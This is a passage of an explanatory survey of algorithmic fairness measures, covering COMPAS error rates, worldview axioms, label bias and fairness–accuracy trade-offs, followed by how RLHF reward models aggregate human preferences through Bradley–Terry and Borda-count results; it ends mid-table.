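In the loan example, a group of N applicants contains pN repayers, and the model approves pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every repayer it approves, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of approved defaulters, and dividing that number by the total number of defaulters, (1 − p)N, gives the FPR.

Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 applicants, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

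| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Repayers approved | 400 | 160 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 | 40 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 20% |

This model has equality of opportunity and equal predictive value. But a would-be defaulter in the left-hand group is four times as likely to get a loan, and the approval rates are far apart. The bank could bring the approval rates together only by giving up one of the other two measures, because

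approval rate × PPV = p × (1 − FNR).

Each side is the share of the whole group who both get a loan and repay it. If p differs between two groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the model approves no repayers.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because the program also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

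A developer can therefore choose which quantity to let vary. Chouldechova calculated that matching the two groups' false positive rates while keeping predictive value equal would mean raising the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%, so the program would miss most of those who reoffend. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let predictive value differ, since even a small difference allows many more combinations of error rates.

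The equation holds for any model, but how much a false positive matters depends on its consequences. Chouldechova considers courts that punish defendants more severely if they are rated high-risk, so a false positive means an undeserved penalty. Some American probation services use risk scores to decide who gets help, so a false positive may even benefit the person being scored.

The base rates are less certain than the equation. The records count only people whom the authorities caught, and according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The records would show exactly 51% and 39% if 60% of each group reoffended and the police caught 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. These catch rates are made up, but the COMPAS data could not rule them out.

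### Constructs and worldviews

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) offers a way to make such assumptions explicit by describing a decision in terms of three spaces. The *construct space* contains the qualities the decision-maker would ideally use, the *observed space* contains the available data, and the *decision space* contains the possible outcomes. For example, a college may care about applicants' perseverance, observe their answers to a questionnaire about it, and decide whom to admit.

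Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar decisions. Nobody can check this directly because the construct space is unobservable, so the decision-maker has to adopt a *worldview axiom*, an assumption about how the data relate to the construct in different groups.

The axiom "what you see is what you get" holds that the data preserve the differences between people almost exactly. For some small number ε, every two people x and y satisfy

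|distance between x and y in the construct space − distance between them in the observed space| ≤ ε.

For a college, this means that some combination of grades and test scores compares applicants' true ability correctly, whatever group they come from.

The axiom "we're all equal" holds that every group has nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, although individuals within a group may differ a lot. It follows that if the data show a gap between groups, the measurement must have produced it. Friedler and colleagues also allow a normative reading, on which the groups may really differ at the time of the decision, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of their schools. On this reading, the college should treat the groups as equal anyway. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but evidence about ability could refute the factual claim, whereas someone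 who rejects the normative one has to argue about what the college owes its applicants.

If "what you see is what you get" is true, a college can be fair by giving similar decisions to applicants with similar data, which is called *individual fairness*. If "we're all equal" is true, the college can avoid discrimination by giving every group the same pattern of decisions, such as equal approval rates. Each policy fails if the other axiom is true instead. If the college treats applicants with equal test scores alike, any distortion in the test carries over into its decisions. If one group is better prepared and the college equalises approval rates, it rejects some of that group's members in favour of less prepared applicants from the other group.

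Individual fairness is also hard to satisfy with yes-or-no decisions. If a college admits everyone who scores at least 1,200, applicants with 1,199 and 1,200 are nearly identical but get opposite results. Friedler and colleagues prove that the same problem affects any rule that assigns people to two or more separate outcomes from a limited set. A bank could avoid it by varying the size of a loan smoothly with the applicant's score.

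The choice of construct also involves a value judgment. A college might want to reward what applicants have achieved by the time they apply, or the potential they were born with. An exam could measure achievement well and inborn potential badly, so someone could accept "what you see is what you get" for achievement and reject it for potential.

### Matching measures to worldviews

Friedler and colleagues sort measures into broad families. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, ask whether particular measures prevent *disparity amplification*. For the bank, this happens when two groups' approval rates differ by more than their true repayment rates do. Yeom and Tschantz say that a worldview supports a measure if every model that satisfies the measure avoids amplification, and if a perfectly accurate model always satisfies it.

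| Measure | If "we're all equal" is true | If "what you see is what you get" is true |
|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | Supported | Rules out a perfectly accurate model when groups differ |
| Equalised odds | Can allow amplification | Supported |
| Equal predictive value | Can allow amplification | Can allow amplification |

The support for equalised odds does not extend to equality of opportunity alone, which allows false positive rates to differ between groups. Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of another would repay a loan. A bank could approve 80% of the repayers in both groups, but 40% of the defaulters in the first and none in the second. It would then approve 60% of the first group and 16% of the second, a gap of 44 percentage points, although the groups' repayment rates differ by only 30.

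Equal predictive value is weaker still. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another would repay. A model could approve 99% of the first group and 1% of the second, with 60.1% of approved applicants and 49.9% of refused applicants in each group being people who would repay. Its predictive value would be the same for both groups, but their approval rates would differ by 98 points while their repayment rates differ by only 10.

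Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either axiom is exactly true in practice, so they define a range of positions between them. A number α, from 0 to 1, is the share of the recorded gap that is real, and the gap in approvals may be at most α times the recorded gap. If the records show repayment rates of 60% and 40% and the bank thinks half of that gap is real, α is 0.5 and approval rates may differ by up to 10 percentage points. The bank still can't determine α from its records, and people who agree about how to treat groups could disagree about α because they have different views of history.

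Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the main disagreement is over why groups differ, though researchers often treat individual and group fairness as rival principles. Each has versions that suit either explanation, unjust conditions or personal choices. Suppose a college thinks that unjust conditions lower one group's entrance test scores by an average of 100 points. It could aim for equal admission rates, a group measure, or treat a 1,500 from that group like a 1,600 from another, an individual measure. A college that attributes the gap to personal choices could instead compare raw scores, an individual measure, or use a group measure that accepts different admission rates.

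Binns links equal false positive rates in the COMPAS dispute to a belief in structural bias, whereas Yeom and Tschantz link equalised odds to the belief that the records are accurate. These views are compatible because bias can enter through either the program or the records. Comparing error rates can reveal that the program predicts less well for one group if the records of who reoffended are accurate, but biased records make the error rates biased too. A belief in structural bias therefore doesn't by itself determine which measure someone should use.

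### What equal numbers can hide

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, object to the way researchers use all these measures. Political philosophers distinguish *ideal theory*, in which they describe a perfectly just world and judge the real one by how far it falls short, from *non-ideal theory*, in which they start with actual injustices and ask what caused them and who should put them right. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that using a fairness measure is a small-scale form of ideal theory, because researchers assume that some number would be equal in a just world and treat any gap as the thing to fix.

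One problem is that the measures only compare groups. A judge who refuses parole to everyone, whatever the facts of their cases, has equal approval rates across groups and satisfies equalised odds. The prisoners can still complain that the judge ignored their right to a proper hearing.

Gaps of the same size can also have different causes. In American universities, Asian students are represented at a higher rate than white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are represented at a lower rate partly because of a history of discrimination. A measure that requires equal approval rates treats both gaps as the same kind of fault. Fazelpour and Lipton think people need to know how a gap arose before they can decide whether to close it and who should do so.

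Closing a gap without that knowledge can do harm. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a study of graduate admissions in computer science that used a method for equalising men's and women's acceptance rates without considering gender directly. The model used applicants' fields of interest as a substitute for gender. It favoured all applicants to fields that already attracted many women, such as human–computer interaction, and penalised women who applied to fields with few, such as machine learning.

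This perspective changes how to interpret the mathematical conflict between measures. A bank controls its own decisions, but not the schools, employers and earlier lenders that affected applicants' finances. The equations show that the bank can't remove every gap on its own, but they don't show that fairness is impossible. Fazelpour and Lipton accept that learning the causes of these gaps takes expert knowledge and many value judgments, and the bank has to decide about tomorrow's applicants before that work is done. They regard fairness measures as useful for finding gaps that deserve investigation, and Yeom and Tschantz likewise present theirs as diagnostic tests.

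### How researchers set fairness against accuracy

Much of this research aims to make models fairer while losing as little accuracy as possible. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) identify four assumptions behind it: that accuracy and fairness are opposed, that mathematical equality can represent fairness, that researchers can measure both without considering history, and that collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable remedy.

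The assumption of opposition comes from the way researchers set up the problem. They borrow a method that suits a factory with a fixed supply of steel, where making more cars means making fewer planes. A researcher asks for the most accurate model among those that satisfy some fairness measure. Since these are a subset of all possible models,

highest accuracy among the fair models ≤ highest accuracy among all models.

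This is always true, and it makes fairness appear to require a sacrifice. Cooper and Abrams point out that researchers write about the "cost of fairness" but seldom about what is lost in pursuing accuracy, so fairness is treated as the goal that needs justifying.

Cooper and Abrams go too far when they say that the language of optimisation necessarily puts fairness and accuracy in conflict. If one of the most accurate models is also fair, adding a fairness requirement doesn't lower the best achievable accuracy, and optimisation can reveal this. The method does, however, rule out in advance any finding that a fairness requirement raises accuracy on the data used to choose the model. If those data contain errors, the requirement might still raise accuracy in the real world.

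Some recent work assumes a stronger conflict between fairness and accuracy. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) proposes the equation F × A = K, where F is fairness, A is accuracy and K is a constant for each dataset. This can't be a general law. If F measured equality of opportunity on a scale from 0 to 1, a model that is always right would have F = 1 and A = 1, so K would be 1. A model with 80% accuracy on the same dataset would then need a fairness of 1.25, which is above the maximum. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) makes the milder assumption that a trade-off exists, and offers a method for adjusting the balance after people have started using a model.

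Cooper and Abrams criticise equality because treating people fairly can require treating them differently. Affirmative action departs from a point-for-point comparison of test scores to correct for unequal chances. A defender of fairness measures can reply that this still equalises estimated ability, as in Binns's example of adding 100 points. The reply works less well for reparation. Suppose a bank refused loans to a neighbourhood for decades and now wants to make up for it by approving a larger share of applicants there than elsewhere. A measure that requires equal approval rates would classify this as unfair, even if most people thought the bank owed this to the neighbourhood.

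### When the records are wrong

Cooper and Abrams's criticism about history bears most directly on accuracy. American lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants, often because of where they lived, a practice known as *redlining*. A record that marks such applicants as likely defaulters has *label bias*, a systematic gap between the recorded label and the true answer. Banks seldom discover such errors about the applicants they refuse.

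Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants from one group would repay a bank, but the bank's records mark only 40 of them as repayers. The bank compares a model that copies the records with one that approves all 60.

| | Copies the records | Approves all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the records | 100% | 80% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Share of recorded repayers approved | 40/40 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% |
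| Share of true repayers approved | 40/60 = 67% | 60/60 = 100% |
| Share of recorded defaulters approved | 0/60 = 0% | 20/60 = 33% |

Suppose a second group of 100 also has 60 repayers, but its records are correct and neither model makes mistakes on it. According to the records, the model that copies them satisfies equality of opportunity, because it approves every recorded repayer in both groups. But it actually refuses a third of the repayers in the first group and none in the second. Equalised odds gives an even worse result. According to the records, the copying model satisfies it and the model that is always right fails it, because the latter seems to approve 33% of defaulters in the first group and none in the second.

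Comparing approval rates would reveal the fault, because the copying model approves 40% of one group and 60% of the other. The ratio is 0.67, and the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But this measure is right only because the example assumes that both groups are equally likely to repay. If only 40 people in the first group would repay, the records would look the same, and equalizing approval rates at 60% would mean lending to 20 people who would default. To tell the two situations apart, the bank could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If about a third of them repay, the records are wrong.

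Cooper and Abrams conclude that when accuracy depends on past unfairness, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is actually one between fairness and unfairness. This describes the table well, where moving from the first model to the second appears to lower accuracy by 20 points but actually raises it by 20. Their conclusion applies only to the extent that the records are wrong, and records can be wrong in some fields and reliable in others. A hospital that confirms each diagnosis with a biopsy has much less reason to doubt its records than a bank that never tested whether its refusals were correct.

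Experiments confirm that biased labels can hide a growing gap in performance between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports tests of models that mark which part of an image shows a particular object. The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels and kept clean copies for comparison. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% on a dataset of faces, the gap shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% as measured with the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% as measured with the clean ones. Developers who relied on the corrupted labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

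*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares label bias with another common problem, having too few examples from a disadvantaged group. Changing some of that group's positive labels to negative in the training data harmed equality of opportunity considerably more than removing examples did. Even with mild label errors, leaving the group out of the training data entirely gave better results than including it. The researchers added the label errors themselves, so the experiments show how much damage label bias can do but not how common it is.

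### Evidence on the size of the trade-off

The best case for a real trade-off accepts the records and looks at the consequences of a decision. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider which defendants a court should detain before trial. They define the *immediate utility* of a policy as

(share of defendants it detains who would otherwise commit a violent crime) − c × (share of defendants it detains),

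where c is the cost of one detention, measured in crimes prevented. Detaining someone with a probability p of committing a violent crime adds p − c, so c is the court's best decision threshold. Suppose c is 0.3. If a fairness rule makes the court release someone with a 50% risk and detain someone with a 20% risk, it loses 0.2 on the first and 0.1 on the second. On these assumptions Corbett-Davies and colleagues are right that fairness has a cost, and other people bear it as victims of crime.

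They state that they count only immediate effects and assume policymakers want to maximise this quantity. Cooper and Abrams object that policymakers also care about the long term, when detention may make someone more likely to be arrested again. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) adds that immediate utility measures the effect on society, while a high-risk defendant would be better off released. Neither objection makes the calculation wrong, but they show that how much is lost by requiring fairness depends on whose interests count and over what period.

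*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) explains how a trade-off can arise even when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the bank scores every applicant. Within each group, repayers' scores and defaulters' scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Repayers score 3 points higher than defaulters on average in group A but only 2 points higher in group B, perhaps because the bank's questions suit group A's finances better. Dutta and colleagues would call group B's labels less *separable*. The table shows what happens if the bank equalises the FNR by choosing a different cut-off for each group.

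| Policy | FNR in group A | FNR in group B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate cut-off for each group | 6.7% | 15.9% | 88.7% |
| Bring group B down to group A's FNR | 6.7% | 6.7% | 87.3% |
| Bring group A up to group B's FNR | 15.9% | 15.9% | 87.5% |
| Most accurate policy with equal FNRs | about 11% | about 11% | 88.1% |

Equality of opportunity reduces accuracy here even if every label is correct. Dutta and colleagues also prove that whenever a fair classifier seems less than optimal on such data, there are "ideal" distributions on which it would be both fair and as accurate as possible. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy against unbiased data.

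The proof shows that such distributions exist mathematically, but not that they describe real applicants. It also assumes that the labels are correct. Cooper and Abrams call this a contradiction, since the same paper warns about biased data. But Dutta and colleagues say the bias is in features such as test scores, which can be misleading even when the records of who repaid are accurate. Their assumption is consistent with that warning, though it excludes cases like redlining.

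Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, studied label bias by simulating data for which they knew both the true labels and a biased version. Their fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the true ones. They built the assumption that "we're all equal" into the simulation by making the true labels independent of group membership. They say that fairness could reduce accuracy if groups really differ, and that readers should reject their conclusions where the assumptions do not apply.

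Their result also depends on the kind of bias. *Selection bias* arises when the people in a dataset are an unrepresentative sample, for example because a bank kept the files of defaulters from one neighbourhood and lost those of repayers. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the experiments and notes that under selection bias, every fairness method failed except the one Wick and colleagues had designed. It also finds that reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others, corrects selection bias but not label bias. A bank with biased data therefore needs to know which kind of bias it has.

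Measurements from real projects suggest that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is often small. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined problems in which an agency has to decide who gets limited help. Their earlier project chose people in Los Angeles for social services that might keep them out of jail. In the 2020 paper, they studied several other policy areas and found a negligible trade-off in all of them, across different amounts of available help, time periods and sizes of the protected group.

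The loan example suggests one reason. Near the best cut-off, a small move adds about as many mistakes of one kind as it removes of the other, so accuracy barely changes. The most accurate policy with equal FNRs closes a gap of more than 9 points but lowers average accuracy by only about 0.7 points. Something similar may happen when an agency replaces one person near the cut-off with another who needs help almost as much. But Rodolfa and colleagues had to rely on recorded outcomes, so their results don't show how accurate or fair the models were if those records were biased.

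### When a real trade-off remains

Even with correct labels, a bank that insists on equal approval rates must lose some accuracy if the groups' true repayment rates differ. Yeom and Tschantz prove that if these rates differ by D between two groups, accuracy averaged over both groups can be at most 1 − D/2. With rates of 60% and 40%, the limit is 90%. The bank can reach this limit by approving half of each group. It then refuses 10 in every 100 people from the first group who would have repaid, and lends to 10 in every 100 from the second who will default.

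Someone who holds the normative version of "we're all equal" may accept this drawback. They could argue that the gap exists because earlier lenders and employers treated the groups differently, and that the bank should not pass the effects on. But defaulting on a loan can leave a borrower worse off than being refused one, so the policy may harm some of the people it is meant to help. A college place carries less of this risk, so the same person could reasonably favour equal rates in admissions but oppose them in lending.

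A trade-off also remains when a model predicts less well for one group and nobody can improve its predictions. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, notes that errors can then be equalised only by making the predictions worse for everyone else. It adds that researchers in several fields have improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. Whether a trade-off is unavoidable therefore depends partly on how hard people have tried to improve the model.

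If developers can't improve the model, they still have to choose how to make the errors equal. In the loan example, raising group A's false negative rate to 15.9% reduces accuracy slightly less than lowering group B's to 6.7%. Both options satisfy equality of opportunity, but the first refuses more good applicants from group A without giving anyone in group B a loan.

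## What training on human preferences assumes

A developer who wants a chatbot to give good answers has no formula for a good answer, and no record to check answers against, as a bank has when it checks whether a borrower repaid. Many developers therefore ask people to compare answers, and train the chatbot to produce the kind that people choose. In effect, they learn the objective function from human behaviour. This requires assumptions about how behaviour reflects what people want, whether an annotator's click records a preference, and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

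### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, usually starts with a language model that can already answer questions. People called annotators read two of its answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single score, to predict these choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula,

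P(people choose a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r(a) is the score of answer a. Only the difference between the scores matters. If a is 1 point ahead, the formula predicts that annotators will choose it 73% of the time, and if it is 3 points ahead, 95%.

Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this training:

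new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × e^(β·r(a)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.3 points higher. With β = 1 it becomes 1.35 times as likely as the other, and with β = 10 it becomes 20 times as likely. A small error in the scores can therefore have a large effect on the chatbot.

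Developers also reward models for solving problems with checkable answers, so human comparisons may become less important. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider this possible but point out that comparisons are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

### From behaviour to preference

Suppose someone on a diet eats cake every evening. They may like cake more than they mind the extra weight, or they may want to lose weight but give in to temptation. An assistant that orders their groceries should probably buy cake in the first case and not in the second, but the person's behaviour is the same in both.

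*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner. The *reward function*, R, records how much the person wants each outcome. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes. Together they produce the person's *policy*, p(R) = π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. Several combinations of planner and reward function can fit the same behavior, such as a dieter's.

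| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the dieter |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever has the highest reward | R: eating cake is good | They want the cake |
| Anti-rational: does whatever has the lowest reward | −R: eating cake is bad | They hate cake and always do the opposite of what they want |
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0: nothing matters | They want nothing |
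| Weak-willed: gives in to whatever is close at hand | Losing weight matters more than cake | They would be glad if there were no cake in the house |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Watching the dieter for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the whole policy. Asking the dieter helps only if we assume that people mostly tell the truth about what they want, because an answer is one more action.

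Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the far-fetched ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that contains a planner and reward function for the dieter can combine them to get the policy. A few more lines can turn that policy into any of the first three explanations in the table. For the rational one, the program assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. These explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so simplicity can't separate a sensible explanation from one in which the dieter wants exactly the opposite.

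Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the far-fetched ones. It would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is weaker, because human behaviour is complicated and the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. But it would then be shorter by only a few lines of code, and the difference would depend on the programming language.

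The same reasoning need not stop physicists from using simplicity to find the laws of nature, even though they could always write a "law" that merely lists everything that happens. Explanations that make the same predictions are often equally useful to a physicist. But the assistant has to act on one of them, and different explanations would lead it to choose different groceries.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises "normative assumptions". They concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is making a mistake. But they don't share all of them, and in a 1984 study Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

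The paper compares its result to Hume's principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. The comparison combines two questions. The first is what the dieter wants, which is arguably a fact about them even if their behaviour doesn't reveal it. The second is whether the assistant should help them do what they want this evening or what they will wish tomorrow they had done, which is a question about what it owes them.

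Facts about how someone thinks could help with the first question. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it based the decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. But we would first have to know what each part of the program represented, which is much harder to work out for a brain.

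RLHF avoids the problem by using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which people make random mistakes but choose better options more often. If the dieter eats cake on six evenings out of seven, the formula puts cake ln 6, or about 1.8 points, ahead of no cake. It doesn't allow for the possibility that the dieter is making the same mistake six times a week. Similarly, if confident wrong answers tend to fool annotators, the reward model will learn to score those answers highly.

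A more realistic model of mistakes might have the dieter divide the value of anything t days away by 1 + t, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose eating cake is worth 5 that evening, and skipping it is worth 8 the next day. Ten days before, the dieter compares 5/11 ≈ 0.45 with 8/12 ≈ 0.67 and plans to skip the cake. On the evening, they compare 5 with 8/2 = 4 and eat it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that behaviour alone doesn't reveal enough about such people's preferences to determine what would be best for them.

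Other results depend on what researchers assume about mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well. An observer who assumes only that the person's choices become nearly optimal on average can find out their favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how they rank the others. An observer who assumes that the person's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model can estimate the whole reward function.

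Economists have the same problem, because different wants, beliefs or degrees of patience can lead to the same choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances when serving. To do this, the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and restricted the form the beliefs could take. These assumptions are reasonable in professional tennis, but we know much less about what people want when they ask a chatbot for advice.

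A system can also change the preferences it is supposed to learn. One app might gradually persuade a dieter to stop wanting cake, while another might persuade them to stop wanting to lose weight. Many people would welcome the first and object to the second. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that two such situations can have the same formal structure even though we judge them in opposite ways. The mathematics of how preferences change therefore can't determine which kinds of influence are legitimate.

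### From a click to a preference

The cake theorem assumes complete knowledge of what someone would do. RLHF has only a few clicks from each annotator, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these don't reflect a preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

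- *Non-attitudes*, where the annotator has no opinion but answers anyway.
- *Constructed preferences*, where the annotator forms an opinion on the spot, and different wording might have led to a different one.
- *Measurement artifacts*, where the response comes from a fault in the process, such as a misunderstood task.
- *Genuine preferences*, which stay much the same over time and across different wordings.

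To see how stable annotations are, Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, someone scored an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed cases, an annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

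These 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a wider comparison, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges (about 20%) had gaps of at least 15 points. In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

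Random errors in annotators' choices average out, but a shared bias can change which answer gets the higher score. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference between answers A and B, and 80% of the others prefer A. If those without a preference choose at random, A still wins 68% of the comparisons. But if they all choose the longer answer, B, then A wins only 48% and B gets the higher score.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found evidence of systematic errors. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they also appeared among people who had passed attention checks.

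These results show that the verdicts depend on whose ratings developers count, but they do not show that excluding some people improves them. Someone who rates almost everything 100 is bound to be consistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models. Both analyses also use ratings, and both acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers can be an easier task.

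Removing unstable responses also requires a value judgment. It gives more weight to settled opinions than to ones people form while thinking about the question, but someone who hesitates over a hard question may have understood it better. Consistency checks also can't detect every problem, since one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting. Developers might offer different versions of the chatbot if annotators disagree because they want different things, but they should rewrite the instructions if annotators interpret them differently. Audits of the values in preference datasets also have to distinguish between these two causes of disagreement.

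### From many people to one score

Even annotators with stable preferences disagree. The Bradley–Terry formula treats their disagreement as random variation around one true score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the reward model learns if the disagreement is real. They found that it follows a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. Their theorem states that

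r(a) > r(b) if and only if Borda(a) > Borda(b),

provided that:

- developers choose the pairs to compare uniformly at random
- they have unlimited comparisons
- the reward model can give each option any score, whatever scores the others have
- training includes a penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best set of scores exists.

Without the penalty, the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. Raising an option's score always raises its predicted win rate, so options with higher win rates must have higher scores.

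Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job. Answer A gives a firm recommendation, B sets out both sides, and C is a rambling version of B. Sixty percent of annotators rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
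| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, even though a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. Without the penalty, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 points ahead of A, which implies that only 42% of people prefer A to B, when the true figure is 60%. If developers remove C from the comparisons, A wins, even though nobody thinks C is better than B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same pattern, in which five people choose a colour.

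The result also depends on how often each answer appears. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem that covers any mix of answers. If A and B are equally common, B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers. This matters because language models often produce many slightly different versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone has to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as near-copies.

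Developers can change the voting rule without meaning to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair. This produces *Copeland's rule*, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. If A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, A wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) also cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each pair.

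Annotators who understand the rule may have a reason to lie. If the 60% pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, the sums become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A wins. Under *random dictatorship*, which follows the ranking of one randomly chosen person, nobody gains by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that rewards honesty. But random dictatorship gives any small group with extreme views some chance of deciding the outcome.

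Real training meets the theorem's conditions only roughly. In a small artificial experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely matched the Borda count. But a real reward model calculates every score from shared features, so it can't adjust one score without affecting others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. It shows cases in which standard training ranks one answer above another that every annotator prefers. No ordinary voting rule, including the Borda count, does this. Elections also have a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce endless answers that change as training continues. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) examines how such differences affect the way voting theorems apply to RLHF.

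### Defences of Borda and of a single score

B may be the right winner, because it is nobody's last choice, whereas 40% of people like A least. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that please a majority and annoy everyone else. People may want this from a chatbot that millions of them share. Critics object that the Borda count rewards bland answers.

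The better choice may depend on how strongly people feel, but comparisons don't record this. The table gives two sets of utilities, numbers for how much each group values each answer. Both sets produce the same rankings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
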